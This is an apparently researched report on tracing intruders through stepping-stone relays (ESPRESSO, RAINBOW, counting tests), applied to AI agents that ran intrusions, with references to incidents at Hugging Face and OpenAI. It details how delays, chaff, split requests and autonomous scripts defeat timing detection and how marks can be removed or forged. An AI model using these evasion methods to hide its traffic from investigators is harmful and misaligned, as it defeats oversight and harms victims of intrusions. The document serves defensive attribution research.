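ESPRESSO first divides 36 seconds of traffic into 1,200 slices of 30 milliseconds each. For every slice it records nine numbers:

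- the packets sent in each direction, their total and their difference
- the bytes sent in each direction, their total and their difference
- a running measure of how much data has gone each way so far

Slices can still be matched when a relay repackages the data. If C splits one packet into two, the packets after it no longer line up by number, but the hundredth slice still covers the same 30 milliseconds on both sides.

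A transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, then turns each flow into a series of vectors, each a list of 64 numbers that describes about four and a half seconds of traffic. A person couldn't interpret the numbers, but training gives related flows similar vectors.

The training uses three flows at a time. The anchor is the connection from the attacker into the first stepping stone. The positive is the connection from the last stepping stone to the target in the same chain, and the negative comes from a different chain. The network gets a penalty, called the triplet loss:

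L = max(0, d(anchor, positive) − d(anchor, negative) + α)

Here d is the distance between two flows' vectors, and α is a margin that the researchers choose. Say the margin is 0.5 and the related flow is at a distance of 0.2. If the unrelated flow is at 0.9, the sum is −0.2, so the penalty is zero and the network has nothing to correct. If the unrelated flow is at only 0.4, the penalty is 0.3, and training adjusts the network to pull the related flows together and push the unrelated one away. (ESPRESSO actually measures similarity instead of distance, which reverses the signs.)

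The network learns little from most unrelated flows because they are easy to tell apart, so in each batch ESPRESSO trains on the related pairs that look least alike and the unrelated pairs that look most alike. A second, smaller network learns to combine the similarities of all the time windows into one decision. *RECTor* reports that traffic analysis in general is moving towards learned vectors of this kind.

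### How ESPRESSO did on simulated chains

Mathews and colleagues found no public recordings detailed enough to train on, so they made their own. Their simulator sent data through chains of one to three stepping stones. The sender passed some data to the target, the target answered, and the sender waited before starting again. They took the data amounts and waiting times from SSH traffic recorded at a 2017 hacking contest.

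They built five datasets, each with at least 10,000 chains, and kept 1,000 chains from each for testing. The datasets differ in how the stepping stones carried the traffic:

- SSH
- SOCAT, a program that simply forwards data
- ICMP, a protocol for network error and test messages, used here to hide data
- DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, also used to hide data
- a mixture in which each connection used a randomly chosen method

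A detector like this gives each pair a score, and the investigator sets the minimum score for a match. A higher minimum produces fewer false matches but misses more true ones. The table shows the share of related pairs that ESPRESSO found at two false positive rates. The last column is for DeepCoFFEA, an earlier neural network that researchers also built for Tor.

| Traffic | Host mode, 1 in 1,000 | Host mode, 1 in 100,000 | Network mode, 1 in 1,000 | Network mode, 1 in 100,000 | DeepCoFFEA, network mode, 1 in 100,000 |
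|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSH | 99.6% | 91.8% | 99.2% | 71.0% | 2.0% |
| SOCAT | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 34.6% |
| ICMP | 100% | 96.6% | 99.2% | 71.4% | 10.4% |
| DNS | 91.6% | 6.4% | 13.2% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Mixed | 99.2% | 79.0% | 74.8% | 17.4% | 3.4% |

ESPRESSO is clearly better than DeepCoFFEA, but its transformer is probably not the main reason. When Mathews and colleagues gave DeepCoFFEA's simpler network the same time slices and the whole recording at once, it came close to ESPRESSO on most types of traffic.

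Connections hidden in DNS messages were by far the hardest to match by timing. The program that hid the data checked for new data on its own schedule, so data had to wait for the next check and its original timing was lost. The control script at Hugging Face, which checked every five seconds, was a more extreme case.

DNS also explains much of ESPRESSO's weakness on mixed traffic. Mathews and colleagues removed every chain that included a DNS connection and used a version of the training that also compares how the vectors change over time. ESPRESSO then found more than 95% of related pairs at a false positive rate below 1 in 100,000. With the DNS chains left in, the same training raised the share of related pairs found in mixed traffic only from 17.4% to 41.3%.

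An investigator tracing a whole chain needs every match in it to succeed. For SSH, ESPRESSO reconstructed 93.8% of chains completely at the strictest setting. For mixed traffic, it reconstructed 75.8% at the 1 in 1,000 setting and none at the 1 in 100,000 setting. A separate network that only estimated the chain's length was right about 92% of the time for SSH and 79% for mixed traffic, though the simulated chains had at most three stepping stones.

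Results would probably be worse on real networks, because all the unrelated flows in these tests came from other simulated chains. ESPRESSO never had to distinguish an attack from web browsing, video or an administrator's ordinary login, and Mathews and colleagues acknowledge that some of this traffic could cause extra false matches. The strictest figures are also based on few errors. Comparing 1,000 test chains with one another gives about a million unrelated pairs, so a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 means only about ten false matches. An intruder who deliberately delays packets can lower the detection rates much further.

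### How many of the matches would be real

A false positive rate of 1 in 1,000 sounds low. But at the gateway that Mathews and colleagues imagine, with ten related pairs among a million each hour, the other 999,990 are all chances to make a mistake:

999,990 × 1/1,000 ≈ 1,000 false alarms an hour

Even if the detector finds all ten true pairs, only about 1% of its alarms are real. The false positive rate has to fall to about 1 in 100,000 before there are as many true pairs as false alarms. In general:

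share of alarms that are real = (true pairs × true positive rate) ÷ (true pairs × true positive rate + unrelated pairs × false positive rate)

With ESPRESSO's results in network mode, the formula gives:

| False positive rate | False alarms an hour | Share of alarms that are real, SSH | Share of alarms that are real, mixed traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 1% | 0.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 9% | 4% |
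| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 42% | 15% |

Mathews and colleagues conclude that the system is practical on networks where attackers use standard tunnelling methods. They partly base this on a figure of 79% for mixed traffic in network mode, but their results give that figure for host mode. The figure for network mode is 17.4%, so the gateway would find about two of the ten real pairs each hour, along with ten false ones. Someone could still check twelve alarms an hour, but most of the real chains would go undetected.

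A match is much more likely to be real when the investigation starts from a known attack. Suppose C had 200 incoming connections at around the right time and one of them controlled the attack on D. With a false-match rate of 1 in 1,000, the investigator should expect only 0.2 false matches among the other 199. If the detector finds the true connection 99% of the time, about 83% of its matches will be real, compared with about 1% at the gateway for the same detector and threshold.

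This only works if the controlling connection is among the 200. With a stored relay there may be no such connection, in which case any match the detector reports will be wrong.

### Does this work when the intruder is an agent?

Nobody appears to have published a test of these methods on an AI agent's traffic through stepping stones. Zhang and Paxson used ordinary login sessions, as did Wang and colleagues, and Mathews and colleagues based their simulations on a contest recorded before language-model agents existed. How well the methods would work on an agent's traffic has to be inferred from how they work and from measurements of agents' traffic in other settings.

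An agent typically sends a whole command, receives the output and then sends nothing while the model generates its next command. *MINT* (2026), a study of traffic from generative AI services, describes how models generate output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the pause is longer when the model writes more before acting. Its length also depends on how long each command takes to run. These pauses will often last more than half a second and will vary in length, as Zhang and Paxson's method requires.

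The matching methods can also work without a person typing. They need a relay that forwards data promptly and a rhythm that unrelated connections don't share. Suppose two unrelated agents each send a command about every five seconds, at random moments. When one sends a command, there's roughly a 1.6% chance that the other will send one in the next 80 milliseconds. The chance of this happening four times in a row is about 1 in 15 million. For two people whose pauses end about once a second, it would be about 1 in 24,000. Each coincidence between agents is therefore stronger evidence than one between people, but there are fewer of them.

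ESPRESSO could have trouble matching an agent's connections because it looks at only 36 seconds of traffic. A person might press dozens of keys in that time, while an agent that waits ten seconds between commands would send only three or four commands. Retraining on longer recordings might help, but no one has shown how much.

*Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) found that the timing and volume of encrypted traffic between users and AI agents were enough to tell different kinds of behaviour apart, because tool calls and stages of reasoning left recognisable bursts and delays. This gives some reason for optimism, but the study didn't examine traffic between an agent and a hijacked machine. Recognising a kind of behaviour is also a different task from matching one session, since many runs might behave the same way at different times.

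Connections from groups of agents are harder to match because their timings may not be independent. *Towards Traffic Modelling of Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that coordination within the system shapes when agents send messages, and that splitting a task among several agents can produce simultaneous bursts. If a coordinator starts twenty agents at the same moment, several connections may show the same pattern. A timing match could then identify the right operation but the wrong agent run.

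Timing is also harder to match when agents share a relay. Zhang and Paxson noted that when an intruder attacks two machines through one stepping stone, the incoming connection mixes traffic from both attacks. When many agents send commands through one container, as on Modal, one agent's activity can fill another's pauses. An investigator may have to separate the agents' traffic before comparing its timing.

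An agent also doesn't have to keep a login open. If it sends each command as a separate short web request, no single connection lasts long enough to contain four coincidences. Investigators could group the requests by address and compare the groups, but the published accuracy figures for these methods don't cover grouped requests.

An agent can also give C a script and let it attack D on its own. C then receives one short command and sends thousands of packets, timed by the script. For such cases, Zhang and Paxson suggested looking for a machine that had long been quiet and began sending just after it accepted an incoming connection. This might identify the right connection on a home router that does little else, but it would produce many false matches on a busy server.

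The closest related research on agents relies much less on timing. *Cross-Agent Campaign Attribution* (2026) tries to link attacks made at different times on different AI agents, using session records instead of network flows. Its strongest results come from the order of tool calls and the writing style of the prompts. It also records delays but does not assume that they are informative in every setting.

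## Can a timing mark added to the traffic make the match more reliable?

Timing comparisons depend on the rhythm the traffic already has. This is a problem when the traffic is a steady stream, or when twenty agents start work at the same moment and share one rhythm. A defender can add a rhythm by having a router delay selected packets by a fraction of a second. The pattern of delays passes through a live relay with the traffic, and a device beyond the relay can look for it. This hidden pattern is called a traffic watermark, or mark for short.

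### Writing and reading one bit

*Active Timing-Based Correlation of Perturbed Traffic Flows with Chaff Packets* (Peng, Ning and colleagues, 2005) describes a marking method for stepping stones that Wang and Reeves proposed in 2003. The method hides bits in the gaps between packets. For each bit, the defender secretly picks several gaps and splits them at random into two groups, so the average gap should be about the same in both. To write a 1, the defender lengthens the gaps in group 1 and shortens those in group 2. To write a 0, the defender does the opposite. A router can only delay packets, so it lengthens a gap by delaying the packet at the end of it and shortens a gap by delaying the packet at the start.

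The reader subtracts the average gap in group 2 from the average gap in group 1. A positive result means 1, and anything else means 0. In this invented example, the defender writes a 1 using delays of 100 milliseconds:

| Comparison | Group 1 gap, before → after (ms) | Group 2 gap, before → after (ms) | Difference after marking (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 → 500 | 460 → 360 | +140 |
| 2 | 300 → 400 | 620 → 520 | −120 |
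| 3 | 700 → 800 | 420 → 320 | +480 |
| 4 | 350 → 450 | 390 → 290 | +160 |
| Average | 437.5 → 537.5 | 472.5 → 372.5 | +165 |

A reader who had only the second comparison would get a 0, because the group 2 gap was much longer to begin with. The average of all four comparisons gives the right answer. Jitter would have to lower the average by 165 milliseconds to cause an error.

Repetition helps because the natural differences are positive in some comparisons and negative in others, so averaging partly cancels them out, while the mark adds 200 milliseconds to every comparison. If the natural differences follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 200 milliseconds, a single comparison gives the wrong bit about 16% of the time. An average of four is wrong about 2% of the time, and an average of sixteen about 0.003%. However, repetition uses more packets for each bit, so the session has to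 last longer.

A full mark contains many bits, and whoever reads it has to allow for a few errors. Peng and colleagues used 24 bits and accepted up to seven wrong ones. If each bit read from an unrelated flow were as random as a coin toss, about 3% of unrelated flows would pass, compared with about one in 17 million if all 24 bits had to match.

### Blind and non-blind marks

This example is a blind mark, which means that anyone checking for it needs only a secret key that identifies the marked packets and the expected pattern. Checking for a non-blind mark also requires a record of the original flow's packet times.

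Blind marks are easier to use on a large network, because the reader checks each flow once and the devices share only the key. A non-blind reader has to compare each flow with every recent record, as in ordinary flow correlation. But a blind mark has to stand out against natural gaps between packets, which may vary by hundreds of milliseconds. A non-blind reader can subtract the original gaps, leaving only the mark and the jitter, so delays of a few milliseconds may be enough.

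Blind marks can also use fairly small delays if the session is long enough. In *SWIRL*, Houmansadr and Borisov (2011) describe a blind design that delays packets by about 18 milliseconds on average and 100 at most. It spreads the mark over 64 two-second intervals, so it needs just over two minutes of traffic. They tested it by replaying the timings of real SSH sessions across PlanetLab, a worldwide network of research computers. They found no errors in about 100 flows in each of three speed ranges, though the slowest flows needed intervals twice as long. An agent that waits ten seconds between commands would leave many intervals empty, so its session would probably have to be longer still.

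### RAINBOW

RAINBOW is the main non-blind design. Houmansadr, Kiyavash and Borisov (2009), in *RAINBOW*, describe it as follows:

1. A router records the gaps between the packets of an incoming flow.
2. It lengthens or shortens each gap by the same small amount, following a random pattern. It holds the first packet back slightly so that no later packet has to leave before it arrives.
3. Beyond the relay, the reader subtracts the recorded gaps from the gaps it observes. If the flows are related, what remains is the pattern plus jitter.
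4. The reader calculates how closely the remainder follows the pattern.

similarity = sum of (remainder × pattern) ÷ √(sum of remainder² × sum of pattern²)

The result is 1 for a perfect match and close to 0, on average, for an unrelated flow. If the pattern is +10, −10, −10, +10 milliseconds and the remainder is +14, −3, −12, +6, the similarity is 350 ÷ 392, or about 0.89. Four gaps could easily match by chance, so RAINBOW uses hundreds.

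In their main accuracy test, Houmansadr and colleagues replayed 100 SSH flows of 5,000 packets each between two PlanetLab computers. They changed each gap between packets by 10 milliseconds, about as much as the network's own jitter. They estimate that 400 packets, or about three minutes of a typical SSH session, are enough to bring the rates of false matches and missed matches down to one in a million each. This estimate comes from fitting a curve to the results, since 100 flows are far too few to observe such rare errors. A modified version of their mark reader still worked after they added 10% extra packets and removed another 10%.

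*Non-blind watermarking of network flows* reports a larger test, which simulated marking on real traffic recordings. For SSH, it compared RAINBOW, using an improved reader and 10-millisecond marks, with a passive method that only observes the traffic. Each figure comes from 10,000 pairs of flows:

| Packets examined | False matches, passive method | False matches, RAINBOW | Related pairs missed, RAINBOW |
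|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 10.3% | 0.24% | 2.9% |
| 50 | 8.8% | 0.01% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 8.6% | 0 | 0 |
| 200 | 9.0% | 0 | 0 |

The comparison is a little unfair to the passive method, which missed almost no related pairs and would probably have made fewer false matches with a stricter threshold. RAINBOW's zeros also don't rule out false matches, because a detector that wrongly flags 3 in 10,000 unrelated pairs would still have about a 5% chance of making no mistakes in 10,000 of them. At the gateway that Mathews and colleagues imagine, that false-match rate would mean 300 false alarms an hour.

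RAINBOW has a much clearer advantage when unrelated flows look alike. Another test used flows from people visiting the same websites at different times and from different places. With 100 packets, the passive method wrongly matched between 2% and 100% of the unrelated flows, depending on the site, while RAINBOW matched none. In the theoretical analysis, marking has almost no advantage when flows have nothing in common. Runs of the same model on similar tasks may well resemble each other as the website visits did, and a mark could then help tell them apart where ordinary timing would fail.

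### When the intruder adds delays and dummy packets

Houmansadr and colleagues did not design RAINBOW to survive deliberate interference, but Peng and colleagues tried to handle such interference, including chaff (dummy packets that carry none of the real activity). Chaff defeats the basic method because whoever is reading the mark can no longer tell which packets carry it.

The solution assumes that every original packet leaves the relay as one packet, in the same order and within a known maximum delay. For each original packet, the reader lists every packet on the other side that arrived within that time. It then looks for the combination whose mark is closest to the original. The reader therefore needs the original packet times as well as a key. The two devices' clocks also have to agree, or the reader has to know the difference between them.

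Checking every combination would take far too long, so Peng and colleagues tested three shortcuts. They used 91 recorded SSH and Telnet sessions of more than 1,000 packets each, with random delays of up to eight seconds and up to five chaff packets a second.

| Method | How it chooses packets | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Takes the packets that best fit the mark, even if they are out of order | Found every related pair, but its false positive rate reached about 50% |
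| Greedy+ | Starts from the Greedy choice, restores the order, then improves the fit step by step | Best overall balance |
| Greedy* | Tries many more combinations, up to a fixed limit | Sometimes missed pairs because it reached the limit |

With delays of up to seven seconds and at least two chaff packets a second, all three found nearly every related pair, while the basic method found almost none. Without chaff, Greedy+ and Greedy* found more than 40%, compared with less than 10% for the best passive method tested.

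Chaff improved detection because it gives the detector more packets to choose from, so some combination is more likely to fit the mark. The same is true of unrelated flows, so false matches rose as well. A match in heavy chaff is therefore weaker evidence, even though the detector finds more of the related pairs. The false positive rates of Greedy+ and Greedy* were still up to about 40% lower than the passive method's.

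Peng and colleagues measured how much computation each method needed by counting the packets it had to check. On related pairs, Greedy+ needed up to about 40 times fewer checks than the passive method. On unrelated pairs, it needed about half as many at best. The result for unrelated pairs matters more in practice because nearly all pairs on a real network are unrelated.

The marks also used delays of 600 milliseconds. A person typing would notice them, but an agent that already waits several seconds for its model might not be slowed much. There are theoretical limits to how much delay and chaff any matching method can withstand.

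### Where the marker and the reader have to be

A defender can mark traffic only while it passes through a point they control, not after it has been recorded. Someone also has to record the traffic beyond the relay in enough detail to read the mark.

The victim, D, can add a mark by delaying its own replies, which travel back through C and B towards A. If C's internet provider looked for the mark, it could pick out the connection from C to B, and B's provider could then pick out the one from B to A. But D would have to let the intrusion continue during the trace, and each provider would have to help before the agent disconnected. Once Hugging Face had cut off its attacker, there was no live traffic left to mark.

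The strength of the mark also matters. Cao, Cheng and Liu (2026), in *A Queueing-Stability Criterion for Causal IPD-QIM Network Flow Watermarking*, studied a design that rounds each gap between packets up to a point on a regular scale, with one set of points for 0 and another for 1. Jitter makes the bits unreadable if the points are too close together, but if they are too far apart, packets arrive faster than the router can release them, and the delay grows until the connection fails. In one simulation, with an average gap of 20 milliseconds and jitter of 2 milliseconds, the usable spacing between points in the same set was about 21 to 80 milliseconds. Based on tests with recorded traffic, Cao and colleagues recommended choosing the spacing for the busiest connection, because an average across connections can hide an overload in one of them.

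A test on the live Tor network shows that a mark can survive several real relays. In *ActiveFlowMark*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed the speed of a whole connection. One pattern slowed it down and sped it up every 30 seconds. They controlled both a gateway near the user and the relay where the traffic left Tor. Their detector made 7 errors when deciding which of 1,975 test flows were marked. Four were false alarms among the 986 unmarked flows, a rate of about 1 in 250, which would be far too high for searching a large network. The detector could also tell three patterns apart, but three are too few to give each of several hundred agent runs its own mark.

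### Can an intruder detect or remove a mark?

Researchers have shown that an attacker can find and remove some timing marks. *Active Timing Based Techniques for Attack Attribution through Stepping Stones* (2006), a doctoral thesis, reports successful attacks on three families of designs. In some cases an attacker could also copy a mark onto an unrelated connection, so a matching mark could point to an innocent party.

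Defenders have responded in several ways. The thesis itself proposes changes that made one of the designs much more resistant. Houmansadr and Borisov gave each flow a different pattern, because a pattern repeated across many flows is easier to discover. RAINBOW uses small delays to avoid detection, on the reasoning that intruders who don't know they are being traced are less likely to take burdensome countermeasures. In its original tests, standard statistical tools could hardly distinguish marked SSH traffic from unmarked traffic, but other researchers have since reported a system that detects both RAINBOW and SWIRL.

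Houmansadr and colleagues think a timing mark probably cannot be both invisible and able to survive deliberate interference. An invisible mark must be about as small as ordinary jitter, and an intruder can add much more delay than that. An AI agent can add even more than a person at a keyboard could, because it can tolerate longer delays.

### Could an AI laboratory mark its own agents' traffic?

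A laboratory controls the network where its agents' traffic starts, so it could mark all the traffic that leaves it. If someone later found the mark in traffic from a hijacked machine, it would point to the laboratory even if the source address did not. Hugging Face was missing this information in July 2026.

None of these studies tested a timing mark at an AI laboratory. The closest precedent is Houmansadr and Borisov's proposal that Tor mark all traffic leaving its network, so that its entry points could recognise and refuse any that came back in. They simulated this on 14 flows. Marked flows showed the pattern in at least 17 of 32 places, and unmarked ones in at most 14. But the simulation connected Tor's exit directly to its entrance, and they warn that any relay in between could change which settings work.

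A laboratory would also have to decide who can read the mark. If it published the key, any victim could check for the mark, but anyone could also forge it and frame the laboratory. If it kept the key secret, victims could send the laboratory their packet times to check. They would have to trust the laboratory to report a match against itself, and they would need a reason to ask that particular laboratory.

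To identify a particular run, the laboratory would need a different mark for each run. At OpenAI, that would have meant working out which run was behind each request Artifactory sent.

Even a perfect timing mark would have covered only part of the attack. It might have survived while the container on Modal forwarded live commands, but it would not have survived in the dataset mailbox. Attack code that ran on its own in the container would have produced new traffic without the mark.

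## How much delay and dummy traffic can timing analysis withstand?

An intruder who suspects that someone is comparing connections can make a stepping stone delay packets by random amounts or add dummy packets, called chaff. Both disrupt the patterns that timing analysis relies on. The guarantees a detector can still offer depend mainly on how much delay the intruder will tolerate.

### Why short delays can't hide a long connection

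Donoho, Flesia and colleagues (2002), in *Multiscale Stepping-Stone Detection*, were the first to study the limits of this kind of evasion. They assumed that the intruder is working interactively and will tolerate only limited delay. Within that limit, a stepping stone may shift packets in time, and it may add dummy packets that a later machine removes. They found that these changes hide the similarity between two connections over short periods but not over longer ones.

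Suppose C forwards about one packet a second and can delay each packet by up to five seconds. If a monitor counts the packets in every second, the counts going in and coming out will barely match. If it counts them in ten-minute periods, only packets from the last five seconds of a period can be delayed into the next, so the two counts usually differ by just a few packets. That is small compared with the natural variation between periods, which is about 24 packets either way if they arrive at random, so a busy period going in still looks busy coming out.

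Donoho and colleagues used wavelets, a mathematical tool that separates fast changes in a signal from slow ones, to compare connections over many time scales. They say this defeats the evasion "at least in principle", if the connection lasts long enough.

### Counting packets

He and Tong, in *Detecting Encrypted Interactive Stepping-Stone Connections*, credit Blum, Song and Venkataraman (2004) with the first methods that come with a proven number of packets. The basic method only counts packets, and it relies on four assumptions:

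- Every packet that enters C leaves it as one packet, and nobody adds chaff.
- No packet waits in C for longer than a fixed maximum delay.
- The intruder can send at most p packets within that delay.
- Unrelated flows are independent, and each sends its packets at random moments with a steady average rate. Mathematicians call this a Poisson process.

The first three assumptions mean that C never holds more than p of the intruder's packets at once. A monitor can keep a running total, adding 1 for each packet that enters C on one connection and subtracting 1 for each packet that leaves on the other. If the connections are related, the total never moves more than p away from its starting value.

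If the two connections are unrelated and equally busy, the next packet is as likely to come from one as from the other. The total therefore follows a random walk, going up or down by 1 with equal probability. Nothing pulls it back towards zero, so it eventually moves more than p away and the monitor can rule the pair out. This tends to happen sooner if one connection is busier than the other.

The number of packets this takes grows with the square of the distance. If the total is currently T, its square after the next packet will be either (T + 1)² or (T − 1)², which average T² + 1. The average square therefore grows by 1 with every packet, so the total is typically about 10 away from zero after 100 packets and about 20 away after 400. An unrelated pair takes exactly (p + 1)² packets on average to first get p + 1 away from zero.

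Some unrelated pairs take longer than average, but no more than half of them can take over twice the average. A group of 2(p + 1)² packets therefore exposes at least half of all unrelated pairs. Blum and colleagues' method starts a new count with each group, so each group at least halves the chance that an unrelated pair survives. To get the chance of a false match down to δ, it needs:

packets = 2(p + 1)² × log₂(1/δ)

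If p is 10, a group has 2 × 11² = 242 packets. Each group halves the chance, so it falls below 1 in 1,000 after ten groups, or 2,420 packets, and below 1 in 100,000 after 17 groups, or 4,114 packets. If each connection averages one packet a second, the monitor receives two a second and needs about 20 minutes to reach the first threshold and 34 to reach the second.

### A faster test

He and Tong improved on this by keeping one running total for the whole session and recording its highest and lowest values. Their test rejects a pair as soon as these differ by more than p. Suppose p is 10, and the total climbs to 6 and then falls to −5. The older test doesn't reject the pair, because the total stays within 10 of zero. He and Tong's test does, because the highest and lowest values differ by 11.

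If the assumptions hold, their test never misses a related pair. After n packets, its chance of a false match is at most:

(p + 1) × ρⁿ ÷ (1 − ρ), where ρ = cos(π ÷ (p + 2))

This table uses both formulas to show how many packets guarantee a false positive rate below 1 in 100,000:

| Most packets in C at once (p) | Blum and colleagues | He and Tong |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4,114 | 499 |
| 20 | 14,994 | 1,872 |
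| 100 | about 347,000 | about 50,000 |

The table exaggerates the improvement because Blum and colleagues' formula understates how well their test performs. He and Tong calculate that, when p is large, their own test needs at most about 30% as many packets as Blum and colleagues' test to reach the same very low false positive rate.

With either test, an investigator needs relatively few extra packets to lower the false positive rate. When p is 10, He and Tong's test requires 366 packets for a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000 and 499 for a rate of 1 in 100,000. Extra delay has a larger effect. If an intruder doubles the maximum delay while sending at the same speed, p also doubles, and the investigator needs almost four times as many packets.

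### When the assumptions fail

Real relays can break the first assumption even when nobody is trying to evade detection, because they sometimes send one incoming packet out as two. Each split permanently shifts the running total by 1, so eleven splits would make a test with p set to 10 reject a genuine pair.

The assumption of random timing is also doubtful. Vern Paxson, one of Donoho's co-authors, had co-written a 1995 paper, *Wide-Area Traffic: The Failure of Poisson Modeling*, which showed that real network traffic often doesn't fit this assumption. The problem is worst for automated traffic. Two unrelated machines that each check a server every five seconds will send almost the same number of packets for hours, so a counting test would report a match.

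Without a limit on delay, there is no guarantee. C could hold any number of packets, so p has no upper limit and no recording is long enough. In practice, investigators would have to guess a value for p. If they guess too low, they reject the connection they are looking for, and if they guess too high, the session may end before they have enough packets to rule anything out.

*Detecting encrypted stepping-stone connections* (He and Tong, 2007) offers a way around this against some intruders. One of its methods assumes a limit on how many packets the relay can hold at once, rather than on how long it can hold them. The running total then stays within bounds even if a packet waits for an hour.

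### How much chaff it takes

The counting method can tolerate a few dummy packets. If each group contains up to k of them, the running total for a related pair can move as far as p + k, so the group has to grow to 2(p + k + 1)² packets. The tolerated share of dummy packets is highest when k is p + 1, which allows one in every 8(p + 1). With p at 10, that is one in 88, or about 1% of the traffic. The method might still work with more dummy packets than that, but the guarantee no longer holds.

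In 2007, Ting He and Lang Tong proposed tests that tolerate dummy traffic in proportion to the attack's own traffic. They proved that, if the traffic is Poisson, the tests' false positive rate falls towards zero as the recording gets longer.

There must be a point beyond which no timing test can work. Kampasi, Zhang and colleagues note in *Improving Stepping Stone Detection Algorithms using Anomaly Detection Techniques* that Blum and colleagues gave bounds on the chaff, or dummy traffic, an intruder would need to escape detection. If two related flows behave exactly like two unrelated ones, their timing holds no evidence of the link. The limit depends on how much real traffic the related flows could carry while still looking unrelated.

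Suppose the relay can hold at most M packets, and both flows look random and equally busy. The number of packets it holds then wanders at random between 0 and M, and in the long run it spends an equal share of steps at each of those M + 1 values. When the relay is empty, it has nothing real to send, so the next outgoing packet must be chaff. When it is full, it has no room for the next incoming packet, so that one must be chaff too. This gives:

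smallest share of chaff = 1 ÷ (M + 1)

A relay that holds ten packets can make its flows indistinguishable from unrelated ones only if at least 1/11 of the packets in each flow, or about 9%, are chaff. With less chaff, the flows must differ from unrelated ones in some way, though finding the difference might take a very long recording.

If the limit is instead on how long the relay can delay a packet, M becomes the average number of packets that one flow sends during the longest delay. If the longest delay equals the average gap between packets, at least half the packets must be chaff. If it is a hundred times as long, that minimum falls to about 1%. A longer delay therefore helps the intruder both by increasing the number of packets the investigator needs and by reducing the amount of chaff the intruder needs.

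*Packet scheduling against stepping-stone attacks with chaff* (He, Venkitasubramaniam and Tong, 2006) proposes using this kind of limit for defence. It shows that if a network randomises when its machines transmit, an intruder who can delay packets only for a limited time has to add a large amount of chaff to escape detection completely, which leaves less room for the attack itself. By the calculation above, though, the defence would be much weaker against an intruder who can wait a long time at a single relay.

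These limits are theoretical, and practical detectors can fail well before reaching them. Longer delays and more chaff both give each packet more possible partners on the other side of the relay. If 20 packets have five possible partners each, there are about 95 trillion combinations, before ruling out those in the wrong order. Peng and colleagues suggest using packet sizes to narrow the choice, since SSH usually rounds sizes up to a multiple of 8 or 16 bytes, but an intruder can remove this clue by padding the packets. According to Mathews and colleagues, recent research has found that many traditional methods detect few stepping stones when chaff is present and false matches must be kept rare.

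### How ESPRESSO coped

Mathews and colleagues also tested ESPRESSO on disguised SSH traffic in network mode. They added dummy packets in irregular bursts, with sizes like those of the real packets, and then added random delays of at most a second each.

The table's middle column shows the share of related pairs that ESPRESSO found at a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000. The last column applies these results to the imagined gateway, where ten pairs in a million are related.

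| Disguise | Related pairs found | Share of alarms that would be real |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0% | 42% |
| One dummy packet for every real one | 49.6% | 33% |
| The same, with light delays | 16.8% | 14% |
| The same, with more frequent delays | 5.4% | 5% |
| The same, with heavy delays | 0.4% | 0.4% |

Mathews and colleagues are a little generous in calling ESPRESSO highly resilient to dummy packets. They report only a modest drop even when these tripled the total number of packets, but it lost about 30% of its detections when the total only doubled. Delays clearly hurt its performance more. Under heavy delays, the gateway would find one related pair in about 25 hours, along with roughly 250 false ones.

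The delayed traffic in the table also contained dummy packets, so these figures don't show the effect of delays alone. They also come from the standard version of ESPRESSO. A version with improved training found 94.6% of undisguised SSH pairs at the same false positive rate, so it might perform better on delayed traffic too.

Retraining on disguised traffic might also help. Mathews and colleagues mention it as an option for defenders but report no results, and they expect that an intruder who can study the detector and adapt to it would still be exceptionally hard to detect.

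ESPRESSO's failure is consistent with the result of Donoho and colleagues, which applies to long connections. ESPRESSO uses only 36 seconds of traffic, divided into slices so short that a one-second delay moves a packet by about 33 slices. Longer recordings with wider slices might recover some of the lost accuracy, but many attacks may not produce enough traffic per connection.

### Looking for the disguise itself

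Traffic that someone has disguised may look odd even when no one can match it. Kampasi and colleagues developed three tests for this, which compare the two directions of a single connection:

- In a normal login session, the far machine quickly echoes what the user types. If the echoes are often late, something may be delaying the packets.
- The gaps between bursts of activity should be similar in both directions. Chaff makes them different.
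- A person usually types something, gets one response and types again, so bursts should alternate. Chaff breaks this pattern.

Kampasi and colleagues tried the three tests on live traffic and on recordings from a company and a university, some with added delays or dummy traffic. The tests gave the right answer about 99% of the time. An overloaded server or a long chain of machines can also make the echoes late. The researchers concede that an aggressive enough attacker could beat any of the tests.

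An unusual connection doesn't show which other connection it belongs with, but it could give a lead to an investigator who has 200 incoming connections at C and no reliable timing match. Mathews and colleagues recommend combining flow correlation with a search for unusual traffic, since a heavily disguised SSH session probably won't look like ordinary SSH.

The echo test would probably work badly on agents, since a response may be slow only because the command takes long to run. The test for alternating bursts seems more promising because agents often wait for one command's output before sending the next. Kampasi and colleagues designed all three tests around people typing, so their 99% figure is weak evidence of how well any of them would work on an agent.

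### How long would an agent wait?

He and Tong justify the limit on delay by describing how an interactive intruder works. Each command depends on the result of the last one, so the intruder can't wait too long for packets or send them too quickly. An agent that works step by step also needs each result before it can continue, but boredom doesn't limit how long it can wait.

Nobody appears to have measured how much delay an agent will accept, or tried these counting methods on an agent's traffic, so the rest is inference. If a task takes 200 commands and a stepping stone delays each command and each output by a minute, the task takes nearly seven hours longer. Few people would wait that long at a keyboard, but an agent could run overnight.

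An agent's tolerance for delay has other limits. Its harness may time out a slow command, its run may have a deadline, or the victim may replace a stolen password. These limits could be minutes or hours. Peng and colleagues tested delays of up to eight seconds, which seems a reasonable maximum for a person but low for an agent. At Hugging Face, the agents' control script checked for commands only every five seconds, yet the attack continued for days.

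If an agent accepts a ten-minute delay and sends one packet every second, C may hold 600 packets at once. The formula from He and Tong then requires about 2.1 million packets for a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000. The monitor would need more than twelve days to collect them.

However, an agent that waits for each result has only one command in transit at a time, however long the delay. If each command fits in one packet, the packets entering and leaving C must strictly alternate. An unrelated pair of streams has an even chance of breaking this pattern with each new packet, so He and Tong's formula needs only 19 packets, or about ten commands, to reach a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000. The smallest share of chaff that could hide the link also rises to a half, because M is 1. Long delays would slow this agent down but do little to protect it from a counting test.

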